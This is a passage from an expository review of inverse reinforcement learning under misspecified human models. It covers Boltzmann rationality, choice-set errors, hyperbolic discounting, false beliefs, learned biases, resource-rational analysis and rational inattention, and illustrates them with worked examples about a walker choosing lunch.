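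The bound can be loose, as the walker with the noodle habit shows. At her true value of u = 1.5, the learner's model predicts the café on 67 per cent of days instead of 30, a divergence of 0.28. If u must lie between 0 and 2, c is about 0.34 for the Boltzmann rule with β = 2. The bound then limits the error in u to about 1.3, which is a weak limit for a scale that runs from 0 to 2. The actual error is 0.86. The bound is more useful when the model is nearly right. A divergence of 0.01 would limit the error to about 0.24.

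Hong and colleagues give an intuition for log-concavity. As the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive should not become attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Their counterexample is a three-by-three grid where going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound where log-concavity fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

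Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship on human behaviour, using Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was from the way people flew. They trained a program to imitate the pooled flights of ten players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect flying therefore put the pad in the wrong place. As they moved the learner's model step by step from the near-perfect pilot to the human imitation, its error in locating the pad shrank.

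This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Only one number was unknown, and the learner's model moved straight towards the right answer. A researcher improving a model of human behaviour doesn't know which direction leads to the right answer.

### Mismatches that the standard models tolerate

Instead of asking how large an error is, Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which kinds of error are harmless. They considered a learner with unlimited data and two standards of success. Under the stricter one, the inferred reward function must rank all policies in the same order as the true one. Under the weaker one, it only has to agree about which policies are best. They then worked out which departures from each standard model leave the result intact:

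| Learner's model | Departures that preserve the whole ranking | Departures that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | a wrong β | any behaviour in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most frequent |
| Maximum causal entropy | a wrong noise parameter | a set with no simple description |

The Boltzmann model therefore meets the weaker standard whatever pattern a person's errors follow, provided that in every situation she takes the best action more often than any worse one. The walker with the noodle habit doesn't meet this condition, because she takes the worse option on 70 days in 100. People who follow the maximum causal entropy model can also fail to meet it, because that model sometimes gives a worse action the highest probability.

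The result about β is consistent with the estimates of 0.17, 0.64 and 1.02. For a walker who can't tell whether the café is open, all three make noodles the better choice, so they rank her policies in the same order. Once the environment changes, the estimates lead to different choices, and Skalse and Abate's guarantee no longer holds. If the café starts opening every day, a program that estimates u at 0.64 will still order noodles, while one that estimates it at 1.02 will switch to the café.

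None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor, or wrong beliefs about where actions lead. The problem with the discount factor comes from a transformation called potential shaping. Attach any number Φ(s) to each situation, and add

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole sequence of steps, the discounted additions cancel out, apart from −Φ of the starting situation, which no choice can affect. A person with discount factor γ therefore behaves the same way with or without them, however large Φ is. Now suppose she uses γ = 0.97 and the learner assumes 0.98. The additions no longer cancel, and each step leaves a remainder of −0.01 · Φ(s′). If Φ is large enough, this remainder outweighs everything else in the reward function.

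In their longer 2024 study, Skalse and Abate measured such errors on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how much reward is lost by pursuing one reward function when another is the true one. They found that the error is not guaranteed to stay below any limit smaller than 0.5, however small the mistake about the discount factor or the environment. They also showed that an arbitrarily small change in a person's policy can produce an error close to the maximum. The proof of this second result relies on people who are almost indifferent between their options. If a walker values two lunches almost equally, she chooses each about half the time, and a slight habit is enough to reverse which one seems better. Skalse and Abate say that such cases may be unlikely, and suggest excluding reward functions that are close to zero everywhere.

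These findings do not contradict the second theorem of Hong and colleagues, because the two address different questions. Skalse and Abate ask whether a small error in the model is safe for every possible reward function, including those with an enormous Φ. Hong and colleagues ask how large the average error is when the learner has already narrowed the candidates to reward functions that each affect behaviour differently. In Lunar Lander, only the position of the pad was unknown, so no candidate could contain a hidden Φ.

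Hong and colleagues' own formula for discount factors also permits large errors. It limits the divergence to

2 · |A| · R · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. In one of their test grids, with five actions and a largest reward of 3, confusing 0.98 with 0.97 gives a limit of 500. A divergence anywhere near that size would allow almost any error in the reward function. In their simulations, the actual errors were small when the divergence was small, but this was a fact about those grids, and the formula does not guarantee it elsewhere.

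Chan and colleagues' results fit both. Their biased people often diverged far from the Boltzmann model, and Hong and colleagues' bound allows large errors when that divergence is large.

Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues' assumptions. Two reward functions can be numerically close and still make opposite actions optimal. Several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and nobody has shown that log-concavity holds in typical cases. These objections matter more as the question gets broader, because a learner can list in advance the places where someone might be trying to land, but not the things she might value in life.

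### Options the person never considered

On the 55 days when the walker acts out of habit, she doesn't consider the café. If the learner were given those days, it could exclude them and estimate u from the other 45, which include 30 visits to the café. The estimate would be 1.5, the correct value. She appears to dislike the café only because the learner wrongly assumes that she considers it every day.

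Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied errors of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye, and she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both packets concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people who showed a robot a route across a grid containing lava, and gave the robot a wrong list of the routes each person had considered. The harm depended on how the robot's list differed from the true one. It was small on average when both lists contained the best route. Compared with a robot that had the right list, a robot whose list was too short lost 0.04 in reward, and one whose list was too long gained 0.04. The loss and gain are equal in size because swapping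 the two lists turns one case into the other. Freedman and colleagues also proved that such errors cancel out on average if the person would pick the same option from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse.

The robot did worse when the best route was on its list but not on the person's. When its list also included everything the person had considered, as in the peanut example, it lost 0.23 on average. When the person had considered some routes that the robot left out, it lost 2.06 on average and 24.7 at worst. In one such case, the person knew only two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the other bad route but included several shorter ones with less lava. The person's choice was therefore the worst on the robot's list, and the robot concluded that she wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

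Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards a longer list of options, which makes this reversal less likely. But a longer list can also lead to mistakes, as in the peanut example, where the robot included an option the shopper never saw. The researchers also drew most of their lists at random, whereas people overlook things for reasons. When they simulated people who considered only routes that ended at the goal, this bias alone caused the robot a loss of 0.67.

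### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

A less ambitious remedy is to keep the Boltzmann rule but measure β instead of guessing it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues did this separately for each type of feedback in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Steering a robot through a task is harder than saying which of two attempts was better, so the same person may be erratic when steering but reliable when comparing. To measure β, they gave people a known reward function, asked them to respond as if it were their own, and chose the β that made the responses most probable.

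In simulations, setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. If a person's choice is worse than the best option by d, its probability under her true reward function is at most exp(−β · d). For d = 1, this limit is 0.37 when β = 1 but only 0.00005 when β = 10. A learner that overestimates β can therefore rule out the true reward function after a single mistake, while one that underestimates β stays uncertain. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side, which makes sense for the handful of responses in their tests but is less safe with more data. After 100 lunches, a β that is too low exaggerates how much the walker prefers noodles, and observing more lunches won't correct this.

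The simulations also included people with biases that the Boltzmann rule does not describe. Fitting β instead of using a default of β = 1 improved inferences about people who were short-sighted or who judged experiences by their peak, but made no difference for optimists. For short-sighted people, nearly the same β worked whatever they valued, so a β measured on one task carried over to the next. For optimists, the best β changed with the reward function, and when the optimism was strong, no combination of β and reward function closely matched their behaviour.

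Even when the Boltzmann rule fit people's behaviour well, the learner did not always infer the right values. Some extremely short-sighted people behaved almost exactly as the rule predicts, but every candidate reward function explained their behaviour about equally well. A learner that modelled the short-sightedness still did better.

Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method on seven people, who moved through a grid with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from their demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a learner with a fitted β can request comparisons from someone who demonstrates poorly. Horter and colleagues have since adjusted β for individual comparisons of language-model answers.

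Measuring β this way requires people to adopt someone else's goal on request, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult outside the laboratory. It also assumes that people make the same errors with an assigned goal as with their own. The walker might choose between two lunches without error in an experiment and still go to the noodle bar out of habit the next day.

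## Adding named biases and false beliefs to the model

The walker's noodle habit misled the learner because its model left habits out. One way to fix this is to treat the habit as another unknown and infer it together with her values. Suppose she acts out of habit on a fraction h of days and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 2. A record of 30 café days in 100 then gives u = 0.64 if h is 0, 1.5 if h is 0.55, and 1.72 if h is 0.6. All three pairs of h and u fit the record exactly, so the learner can't tell which is right by counting her lunches. Her route to lunch may help, because if she heads for one place and ends up in another, the learner has evidence about how she plans as well as what she likes.

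In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a learner that interprets routes this way. It allows for two departures from ideal planning: false beliefs and a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting.

### Tempted on the way to lunch

Exponential discounting, the usual assumption, applies the same discount factor γ to every step of delay, so a person never changes her mind about two future rewards merely because time has passed. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward at delay d counts for only

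1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and beats $100 in 30 days, which counts for $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person reverses her choice and takes the $100.

In Evans and colleagues' example, a person walks through a grid of streets to find lunch. She can eat at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a doughnut chain. One branch is slightly nearer to where she starts, and the other is on the shortest route to the café. A naive planner expects her later self to share her present priorities, so she sets out for the café by the shortest route, but gives in to temptation when she reaches the doughnut shop on the way. A sophisticated planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

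Both planners follow the Boltzmann rule, with α in the role of β. At delay d, they calculate the expected utility of action a in situation s as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U(s, a) is the immediate utility of the action, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The planners differ only in how they predict a′. The naive planner assumes she will choose a′ as if the delay were d + 1. The sophisticated planner resets the delay to 0, because a′ will be immediate when she chooses it.

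Suppose k = 1 per step, there is no noise, a doughnut is worth 6, and lunch at the café is worth c. The nearer doughnut shop is 2 steps away and the tempting one 3, while the café is 5 steps away by the short route and 7 by the detour. A naive planner sets out for the café only if c/6 is more than 6/3, the discounted value of the nearer doughnut, so c must be above 12. She gives in at the tempting shop only if 6 is more than c/3, so c must be below 18. Her route therefore implies that she values lunch at the café two to three times as much as a doughnut, although she ate a doughnut. A sophisticated planner takes the detour only if c is between 16 and 18. Below 16 she settles for the nearer doughnut, and above 18 she takes the short route because she knows she won't give in.

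The learner doesn't know k, and the range for c depends on it. The naive route implies that c is between 10.5 and 12 if k is 0.5, and between 13.2 and 30 if k is 2. Evans and colleagues therefore computed a joint posterior over everything unknown about the person: her utilities, her beliefs about which places are open, k, α, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. They gave each quantity a uniform prior over a limited range and calculated how probable the route was under every combination of values on a grid.

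For the route that ends at the second doughnut shop, the posterior favoured either a very noisy planner or a naive one who prefers the café, but not too strongly. If the noodle shop was closed, the person could also have taken the detour because she wanted noodles and wrongly believed it was open. From three outings in which one person ate doughnuts twice and took the detour to the café once, the learner inferred a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

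Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew which places were open and saw earlier trips that suggested she liked the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation of the doughnut route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model scored the same three kinds of explanation highest, but the only remaining category was "other", so this agreement is weak evidence. Finally, 50 people judged the three outings, and 54 per cent thought that the walker preferred the café. That is close to the model's 0.59, but the split was only 27 people to 23.

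These experiments tested whether the learner agrees with onlookers, but not whether either was right, because the walker was a drawing and had no values to check. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at inferring values in familiar settings, and they list finding a better standard as a priority for further work. Their model also counts undiscounted utility as what the person really prefers. This is a normative assumption, because we can't tell from the walker's route whether being tempted by a nearby doughnut is a mistake.

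### False models of how the world works

A person can know which shops are open and still misjudge the effects of her actions. For instance, people often ignore inertia when they predict how objects move. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) modelled people who act badly because they plan nearly optimally using mistaken beliefs about how the world works.

Their learner starts with tasks whose reward functions are given and looks for the beliefs about cause and effect that make the person's actions on those tasks most probable. It then holds these beliefs fixed and infers the reward function on new tasks. The method assumes that the person's choices follow a version of the Boltzmann rule, that her beliefs stay the same, and that the learner has an accurate model of how the world works. It also needs several training tasks. If the training data only show someone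 walking towards one target, a belief that every step leads there would explain any step she takes.

Reddy and colleagues first simulated a user who was mistaken about which way each of four buttons would move her on a grid. A learner that assumed she understood the buttons failed to recover her rewards, while one that inferred her beliefs before her rewards succeeded. A third method, which inferred both together, did better than chance but much worse than inferring beliefs first. The researchers relate this to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

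They then recorded 12 people playing Lunar Lander with nine different landing sites. The players' actions made most sense if they believed that the game ran more slowly than it did. A program used this inferred belief to work out where a player was trying to go next, then fired whichever thruster would take the craft there under the real physics. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results support the inferred belief only indirectly. The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which may make the game easier whatever the players believe. The study with people did not test whether the method recovers an unknown reward function.

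Economists have used a known reward in the same way. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an analysis of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues. Anderson and colleagues assume that a server cares only about winning the game, so they can infer what he believes about his chances when he serves in each direction. They attribute the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs. The assumption about reward is plausible in tennis, but few everyday choices have such an obvious goal.

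Inverse rational control doesn't need a known reward, but it assumes more about the planner. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) assume that an animal acts optimally according to its own, possibly false, model of a task. The experimenter knows how the task really works and sees every position and action. They also know the form of the animal's model and reward function, except for a list of numbers θ that describe how the animal thinks its movements work, how noisy its senses are and what it finds rewarding.

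Kwon and colleagues trained a neural network to act optimally for every θ in the family, then searched for the θ that made a recorded path most probable. Because nobody can observe what the animal perceived, the search averages over many possible sequences of perceptions. They tested the method on a task in which a "firefly" appears briefly on the ground and the animal has to steer to the remembered spot, judging its own speed from the texture moving past.

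The estimates closely matched the true values of θ. But the researchers had simulated the animal with a model from the family they were searching, so the test shows that the search works when the assumptions hold. If a real animal stopped short of the firefly for a reason outside that family, such as a lapse of attention, the method would have to attribute the error to a false belief or an unusual reward.

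### What unlimited data reveal about an impatient person

Skalse and Abate (2025) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a learner may be unable to work out what would be best for a person in the long run, even if it knows exactly how she discounts the future. Their proof covers hyperbolic discounting and other non-exponential forms.

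Their example is a woman who can buy a gym membership, at a reward of −1, or go home, at a reward of 0. If she buys it, she can exercise, at −16, and later enjoy the benefits, at 30, or she can go home without exercising. With k = 1, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A resolute planner sticks to her initial plan, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive planner buys it and goes home. A sophisticated planner knows that she would not exercise, so she doesn't buy it.

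Skalse and Abate added Boltzmann noise to each planner and asked what unlimited observation would reveal. Let Q(s, a) be the value that the person assigns to action a in situation s, including the discounted value of what she expects to follow. For naive and sophisticated planners, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some number Φ(s) attached to each situation. The data therefore reveal how much better one action seems to her than another in the same situation, but not how good the situation is overall. This is a generalisation of potential shaping. Skalse and Abate left the exact result for resolute planners open, because a resolute planner's choice in a situation can depend on how long she took to reach it.

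In the gym example, the table gives a second reward function for each planner that leaves the differences the person calculates between her options unchanged.

| Planner | Behaviour without noise | Second reward function (buying, exercising, benefits) | Best plan under it without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | buys and exercises | −1, 24, −30 | go straight home |
| Naive | buys, then goes home | 1, −1, 0 | buy, then go home |
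| Sophisticated | goes straight home | −1, −1, 0 | go straight home |

Under the original rewards, the best plan without discounting is to buy the membership and exercise, for a total of 13. The naive planner may therefore be someone who would benefit greatly from exercise but loses motivation, or someone who likes owning a membership and slightly dislikes exercise. A program that planned without discounting would send the first person to the gym and let the second go home, but it could not determine which one it was helping from any amount of observed behavior.

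Skalse and Abate proved that such rivals are common. Their result covers all three planners and nearly every environment in which each episode ends within a fixed number of steps. If the person and the program discount a reward one step away by different amounts, every reward function has a rival that fits her behaviour equally well but leads to a different policy under the program's discounting.

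The program models her impatience in order to correct for it, and the ambiguity does harm when it tries to do so. Extra assumptions about reward can rule out some rival explanations. Evans and colleagues' learner attached utility only to restaurants, and a learner could similarly assume that nobody enjoys merely owning a gym membership. But these assumptions are about what people value, which the learner was supposed to infer.

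### Learning the planner from data

The methods so far need someone to decide in advance which biases to look for, and a wrong guess can do harm. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and a program acting on this might delete his draft so that he could write it again.

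Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Since an unrestricted planner can fit any reward function, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then added one of two further assumptions:

- The learner knows the person's reward function on some tasks. It trains the network on 7,000 of these and then infers the rewards on 1,000 others.
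- The person is close to optimal. The learner first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The people were simulated, and they moved through small mazes with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each type also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all. To score a learner, the researchers computed the best plan for the reward function it had inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

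Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards earned 89.5 per cent on average, and assuming near-optimality earned about 86 per cent. The same network earned 79.7 per cent when trained to treat everyone as Boltzmann-rational, and 67.0 per cent when trained to treat everyone as optimal.

The gains were modest because the network was a poor planner. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, a learner that calculated plans exactly earned 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 and 86.2 per cent for the two methods that learned the planner. Without noise, the exact learner also beat both methods on all five biases, even though it assumed near-perfect planning. Shah and colleagues suggest the task made this easy, since a biased person who eventually reaches the best square still shows the learner where it is. For a noisy but otherwise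 rational person, however, the exact learner earned only 8.7 per cent, while the other two methods earned about 90 per cent.

The assumption of near-optimality proved essential when no rewards were known. Without the initial training on optimal planners, the learner that adjusted the network and the rewards together earned only 2.6 per cent. Yet when the researchers moved the walls of the maze, this learner predicted 72 per cent of a rational person's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the initial training. Christiano's warning that better prediction need not mean better knowledge of values applies to this result.

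### How separate measurements can constrain a bias

Researchers can always add another bias to the model. After habit, impatience and overconfidence, they could include loss aversion, regret or a taste for variety, and each addition brings at least one more adjustable parameter. Bowers and Davis's complaint about Bayesian models applies here, because a researcher who sees an odd route can pick a bias that explains it. Evans and colleagues' posterior at least assigns probabilities to rival explanations, but only to those that someone thought to include.

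The best reply is to measure the bias in a separate experiment and then hold it fixed. In the doughnut example, knowing that k is 1 limits the café's value, c, to between 12 and 18, whereas knowing only that k is between 0.5 and 2 allows anything from 10.5 to 30. A measurement can also rule out an explanation. If the person's k turned out to be 0.1, she would set out for the café only if c were above 7.5 and give in to the doughnut only if c were below 7.2. No value of c meets both conditions, so naive impatience could not explain her route.

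This reply works only to the extent that the bias measured in the experiment carries over to other settings. A k measured from choices about money over several weeks may not describe how someone behaves on a five-minute walk past a doughnut shop. Shah and colleagues call their own assumption that people plan the same way across tasks very strong, because people probably have special rules of thumb for different tasks. People also learn, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods of this kind, including those of Evans and Reddy and their colleagues, assume that a person's policy stays fixed over time. As with β, measuring the bias requires the experimenter to know what the person wanted during the experiment.

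Tests on people's actual behaviour remain scarce. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) inferred biases in what drivers attend to, using real traffic scenes, but the drivers were computer programs. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who fall short of optimal planning, or on telling whether such people plan badly or hold mistaken beliefs. If a theory derived many biases from a single cause, such as limited computation, researchers would have fewer biases to choose one by one.

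## Modelling people as making good use of limited computation

Resource-rational analysis explains people's biases as results of the time and effort that thinking takes. A researcher starts with assumptions about what a person values and what the person's mind can do, works out which way of deciding would serve the person best within those limits, and uses it to predict behaviour. The resulting planner's errors follow from the assumed limits, so the researcher doesn't have to add habit, impatience and overconfidence one at a time.

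### The best procedure for a limited mind

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that a sensible person with a limited mind will often take the first option that is good enough. Forty years later, Stuart Russell and other artificial intelligence researchers made this idea precise. They called a program bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Every machine has such a program, even though perfect rationality may be beyond any real machine.

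Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this standard to people. The best mind for a given brain is the one, of all those the brain could support, that leads to the highest expected utility over a lifetime. For a single decision, the definition becomes

h* = the h in H that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

Here H is the set of procedures that the person's brain can carry out, and u is the utility of the judgement or choice that a procedure produces. The cost is what she could have gained by using the same time and mental resources for something else. People don't have to solve this equation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and experience have mostly found good procedures already, and that these will often be simple rules.

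Because experience is limited, they also give a weaker definition, in which h* only has to do best on average across the environments that fit what the person has learned or inherited. For the walker with the noodle habit, going to the café was worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, against 1 for noodles. The first definition rules out her habit, because a café habit would save just as much effort and bring a better lunch. The weaker one allows it if she formed the habit when the café opened on only six days in ten, since the café was then worth 0.9. A researcher who doesn't know her history could always suppose this, whether or not it is true.

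The method has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Assume a set of procedures the mind could use, what each one costs, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
3. Find the procedure that offers the best trade between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Where they disagree, revise the problem or the limits and start again, or stop once the assumptions are realistic enough.

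Psychologists usually know the value of an accurate answer in step 2 because they pay participants for it, but a learner trying to infer someone's values doesn't know this value.

### Deciding from a few samples

Someone who can't calculate an expected reward can still imagine possible outcomes or remember past ones, and each of these is a sample from her beliefs. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) ask why people often seem to decide using only one or a few samples, when an ideal Bayesian would use the whole posterior. They calculate how many samples a person should take if time spent on one decision delays the next.

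Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and a person believes with probability 0.7 that it is in the left one. She draws some samples from this belief and opens the box that comes up more often. In the table, one unit of time is the time needed to draw one sample.

| Samples | Chance of finding the prize | Prizes per 1,000 units if opening a box takes 3 units | Prizes per 1,000 units if it takes 100 |
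|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 145 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 61% | 102 | 5.96 |
| 7 | 65% | 65 | 6.07 |
| 9 | 66% | 55 | 6.06 |

No amount of sampling can raise her chance above 70 per cent, which she would get by always opening the left box. A single sample is best when acting is quick, because further samples take more time than they are worth, but she should take seven when acting is slow. Lieder and Griffiths report Vul and colleagues' general result that one sample is best if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining the action.

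A person who relies on one sample opens the left box 70 per cent of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching, and have long known that people and other animals do it when they choose repeatedly between two options that pay out at random. The model also predicts that people will take more samples as the stakes rise, and so choose the better option more consistently. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people did choose the better option more consistently when the payments grew, though they describe the agreement with the model as only qualitative.

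Sampling changes how choices depend on values. If the walker recalls a single trip to the café, she goes there 90 per cent of the time whether u is 1.1 or 10. Suppose instead that she recalls three trips and goes when their average reward is above 1. At u = 1.2, she goes only if all three were successful, which happens 73 per cent of the time. She therefore goes less often than she would with one memory, although the café is the better choice. At u = 2, two successes are enough, and she goes 97 per cent of the time. From these two rates, a Boltzmann learner with β = 2 would estimate u at about 1.7 instead of 1.2, and 3.1 instead of 2.

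### Anchoring as stopping early

When people estimate a number, they tend to stay too close to whatever number they start from. Someone guessing the boiling point of water on Everest may start at 100 °C and not come down far enough. Psychologists call this anchoring. In a well-known case, the digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for products.

Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) explained anchoring with a method that statisticians use to approximate a Bayesian posterior. In their model, the mind starts from the anchor and repeatedly proposes a small change to its estimate. It accepts or rejects each change at random, with probabilities that would eventually make the estimates follow the posterior. The estimates become fairly accurate long before then, so a person whose time is valuable should stop early, while the estimates are still biased towards the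 anchor.

A simplified version shows how the trade works. Suppose a typical anchor is 100 units from the right answer and each adjustment closes, on average, a fifth of the remaining gap. After t adjustments the total cost is

e · 100 · 0.8^t + c · t

where e is the cost of each unit of error and c is the cost of each adjustment. With e = 1 and c = 2, the best plan is to make 11 adjustments, leaving a gap of about 9. If time becomes four times as expensive (c = 8), she should stop after 5, leaving a gap of 33. If errors become four times as costly instead (e = 4), she should make 17, leaving a gap of about 2.

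Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested both predictions in two experiments that varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for error was higher, whether they had generated the anchor themselves or been given it. A fixed bias towards the starting number would not produce these changes. The results show that the number of adjustments moves in the right direction, but not that people make the best possible number.

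Only the ratio of c to e affects when she stops. A person who stops after five adjustments may find thinking tiring or may not care much about the answer, and her estimates are the same in both cases. The experimenters could tell these explanations apart because they set both c and e.

### Planning on a simplified picture

People also save effort by leaving things out of the problem. In 2022, Mark Ho and colleagues proposed that before planning a route, a person chooses which objects to include in her mental picture of the task. A picture's value is the reward she earns by carrying out the resulting plan in the real world, minus the number of objects in the picture.

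Suppose the walker has to cross a park, and each step lowers her utility by 0.5. A pond blocks her direct path, and the way round it is slightly shorter through a gate in a wall.

| Objects in her picture | Steps she ends up walking | Reward | Reward minus number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20, because she meets the pond and turns back | −10 | −10 |
| gate | 20 | −10 | −11 |
| pond | 14 | −7 | −8 |
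| pond and gate | 13 | −6.5 | −8.5 |

The best picture includes the pond and leaves out the gate, because the gate would save her only one step. Suppose the 14-step route passes a bakery. A learner that assumes she had the gate in mind sees her walk further than necessary and infers that passing the bakery is worth at least 0.5 to her. Freedman and colleagues' robot made the same kind of mistake about the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts. Their robot would have needed a list of the options the shopper had noticed, but this model predicts which options a person will leave out.

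In Ho and colleagues' experiments, people navigated grid mazes and then reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model predicted they would include in their mental picture of the maze. These reports provide evidence about that picture besides the route they took, but they depend on people remembering what they noticed.

### Noise as the price of attention

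Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, assumes that taking in information uses up limited attention. It leads to a formula for people's choices that is very close to the Boltzmann rule. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of shoppers who don't become more frugal as their bank balance falls, because checking it takes scarce attention even though it's free.

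Suppose the café is now always open, but it serves stew on some days and salad on others, and the walker has to make an effort to find out which. Let v(a, s) be the reward for option a on a day of type s, and P(a | s) the probability that she takes a on such a day. Let q(a) be the share of all days on which she takes a. She chooses her probabilities to maximise the average over days of

Σ P(a | s) · v(a, s) − λ · Σ P(a | s) · ln(P(a | s) / q(a))

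where both sums run over the options. The first sum is her expected reward. The second measures how much her choice depends on the type of day. It is zero if she behaves the same way every day, because she then needs no information. The price of attention, λ, turns this quantity into a cost.

To find the best probabilities, hold q fixed for a moment. (This is allowed because the average cost is lowest when q is her true average, so the best q and the best probabilities can be found together.) At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another can't bring any gain, so on a given type of day

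v(a, s) − λ · ln(P(a | s) / q(a))

must be the same for every option she sometimes takes. Rearranging this gives the result that Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay published in 2015:

P(a | s) = q(a) · exp(v(a, s)/λ) / Σ q(b) · exp(v(b, s)/λ)

For two options, the log odds are

ln(P(a | s) / P(b | s)) = ln(q(a) / q(b)) + (v(a, s) − v(b, s)) / λ

If every option has the same default weight q, this is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ. A high β then means that attention takes little effort. The standard model leaves out the term ln(q(a)/q(b)), which makes her more likely to choose what she usually does.

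The omission can reverse a preference. Suppose noodles are worth 1, the stew 1.27 and the salad 0.59, with λ = 0.5. If the two dishes are equally common, the formula gives q = 0.2 for the café, and she behaves as follows:

| | Stew days | Salad days |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the café's lunch | 1.27 | 0.59 |
| Days on which she goes there | 30% | 10% |
| Boltzmann learner's estimate, β = 2 | 0.58 | −0.10 |

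The learner is given the right β and what the café serves each day, but it infers that she likes noodles better than stew and would rather go hungry than eat the salad. Its estimates of how much she likes stew and salad are both too low by ln(0.8/0.2)/2 ≈ 0.69. The difference between them is correct, so the estimates show how much better she likes stew than salad, but not whether she likes either better than noodles.

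She usually chooses noodles when attention takes a lot of effort because the café's lunch is worth 0.93 on average, slightly less than noodles. This default doesn't reflect a taste for noodles beyond their value. If the café starts serving stew on 60 days in 100, q rises to 0.52 and she goes there on 65 per cent of stew days. Her values haven't changed, but the Boltzmann learner's estimate for the stew rises from 0.58 to 1.31.

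In the theory, q is her average behaviour, so a learner can estimate it by counting her visits over all types of day. Here that count is 20 in 100, which is enough to correct the estimates if the learner also knows λ. The count has to cover the full range of days she is used to. A learner that sees only stew days would set the default weight to 0.3 and conclude she likes stew and noodles equally.

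Rational inattention also explains mixed choices in fewer situations than the Boltzmann rule does. If every day were the same, the walker would have nothing to find out and would eat at the better place every day. The theory therefore allows the original record of 30 café days and 70 noodle days only if the two lunches were exactly tied or something relevant varied from day to day.

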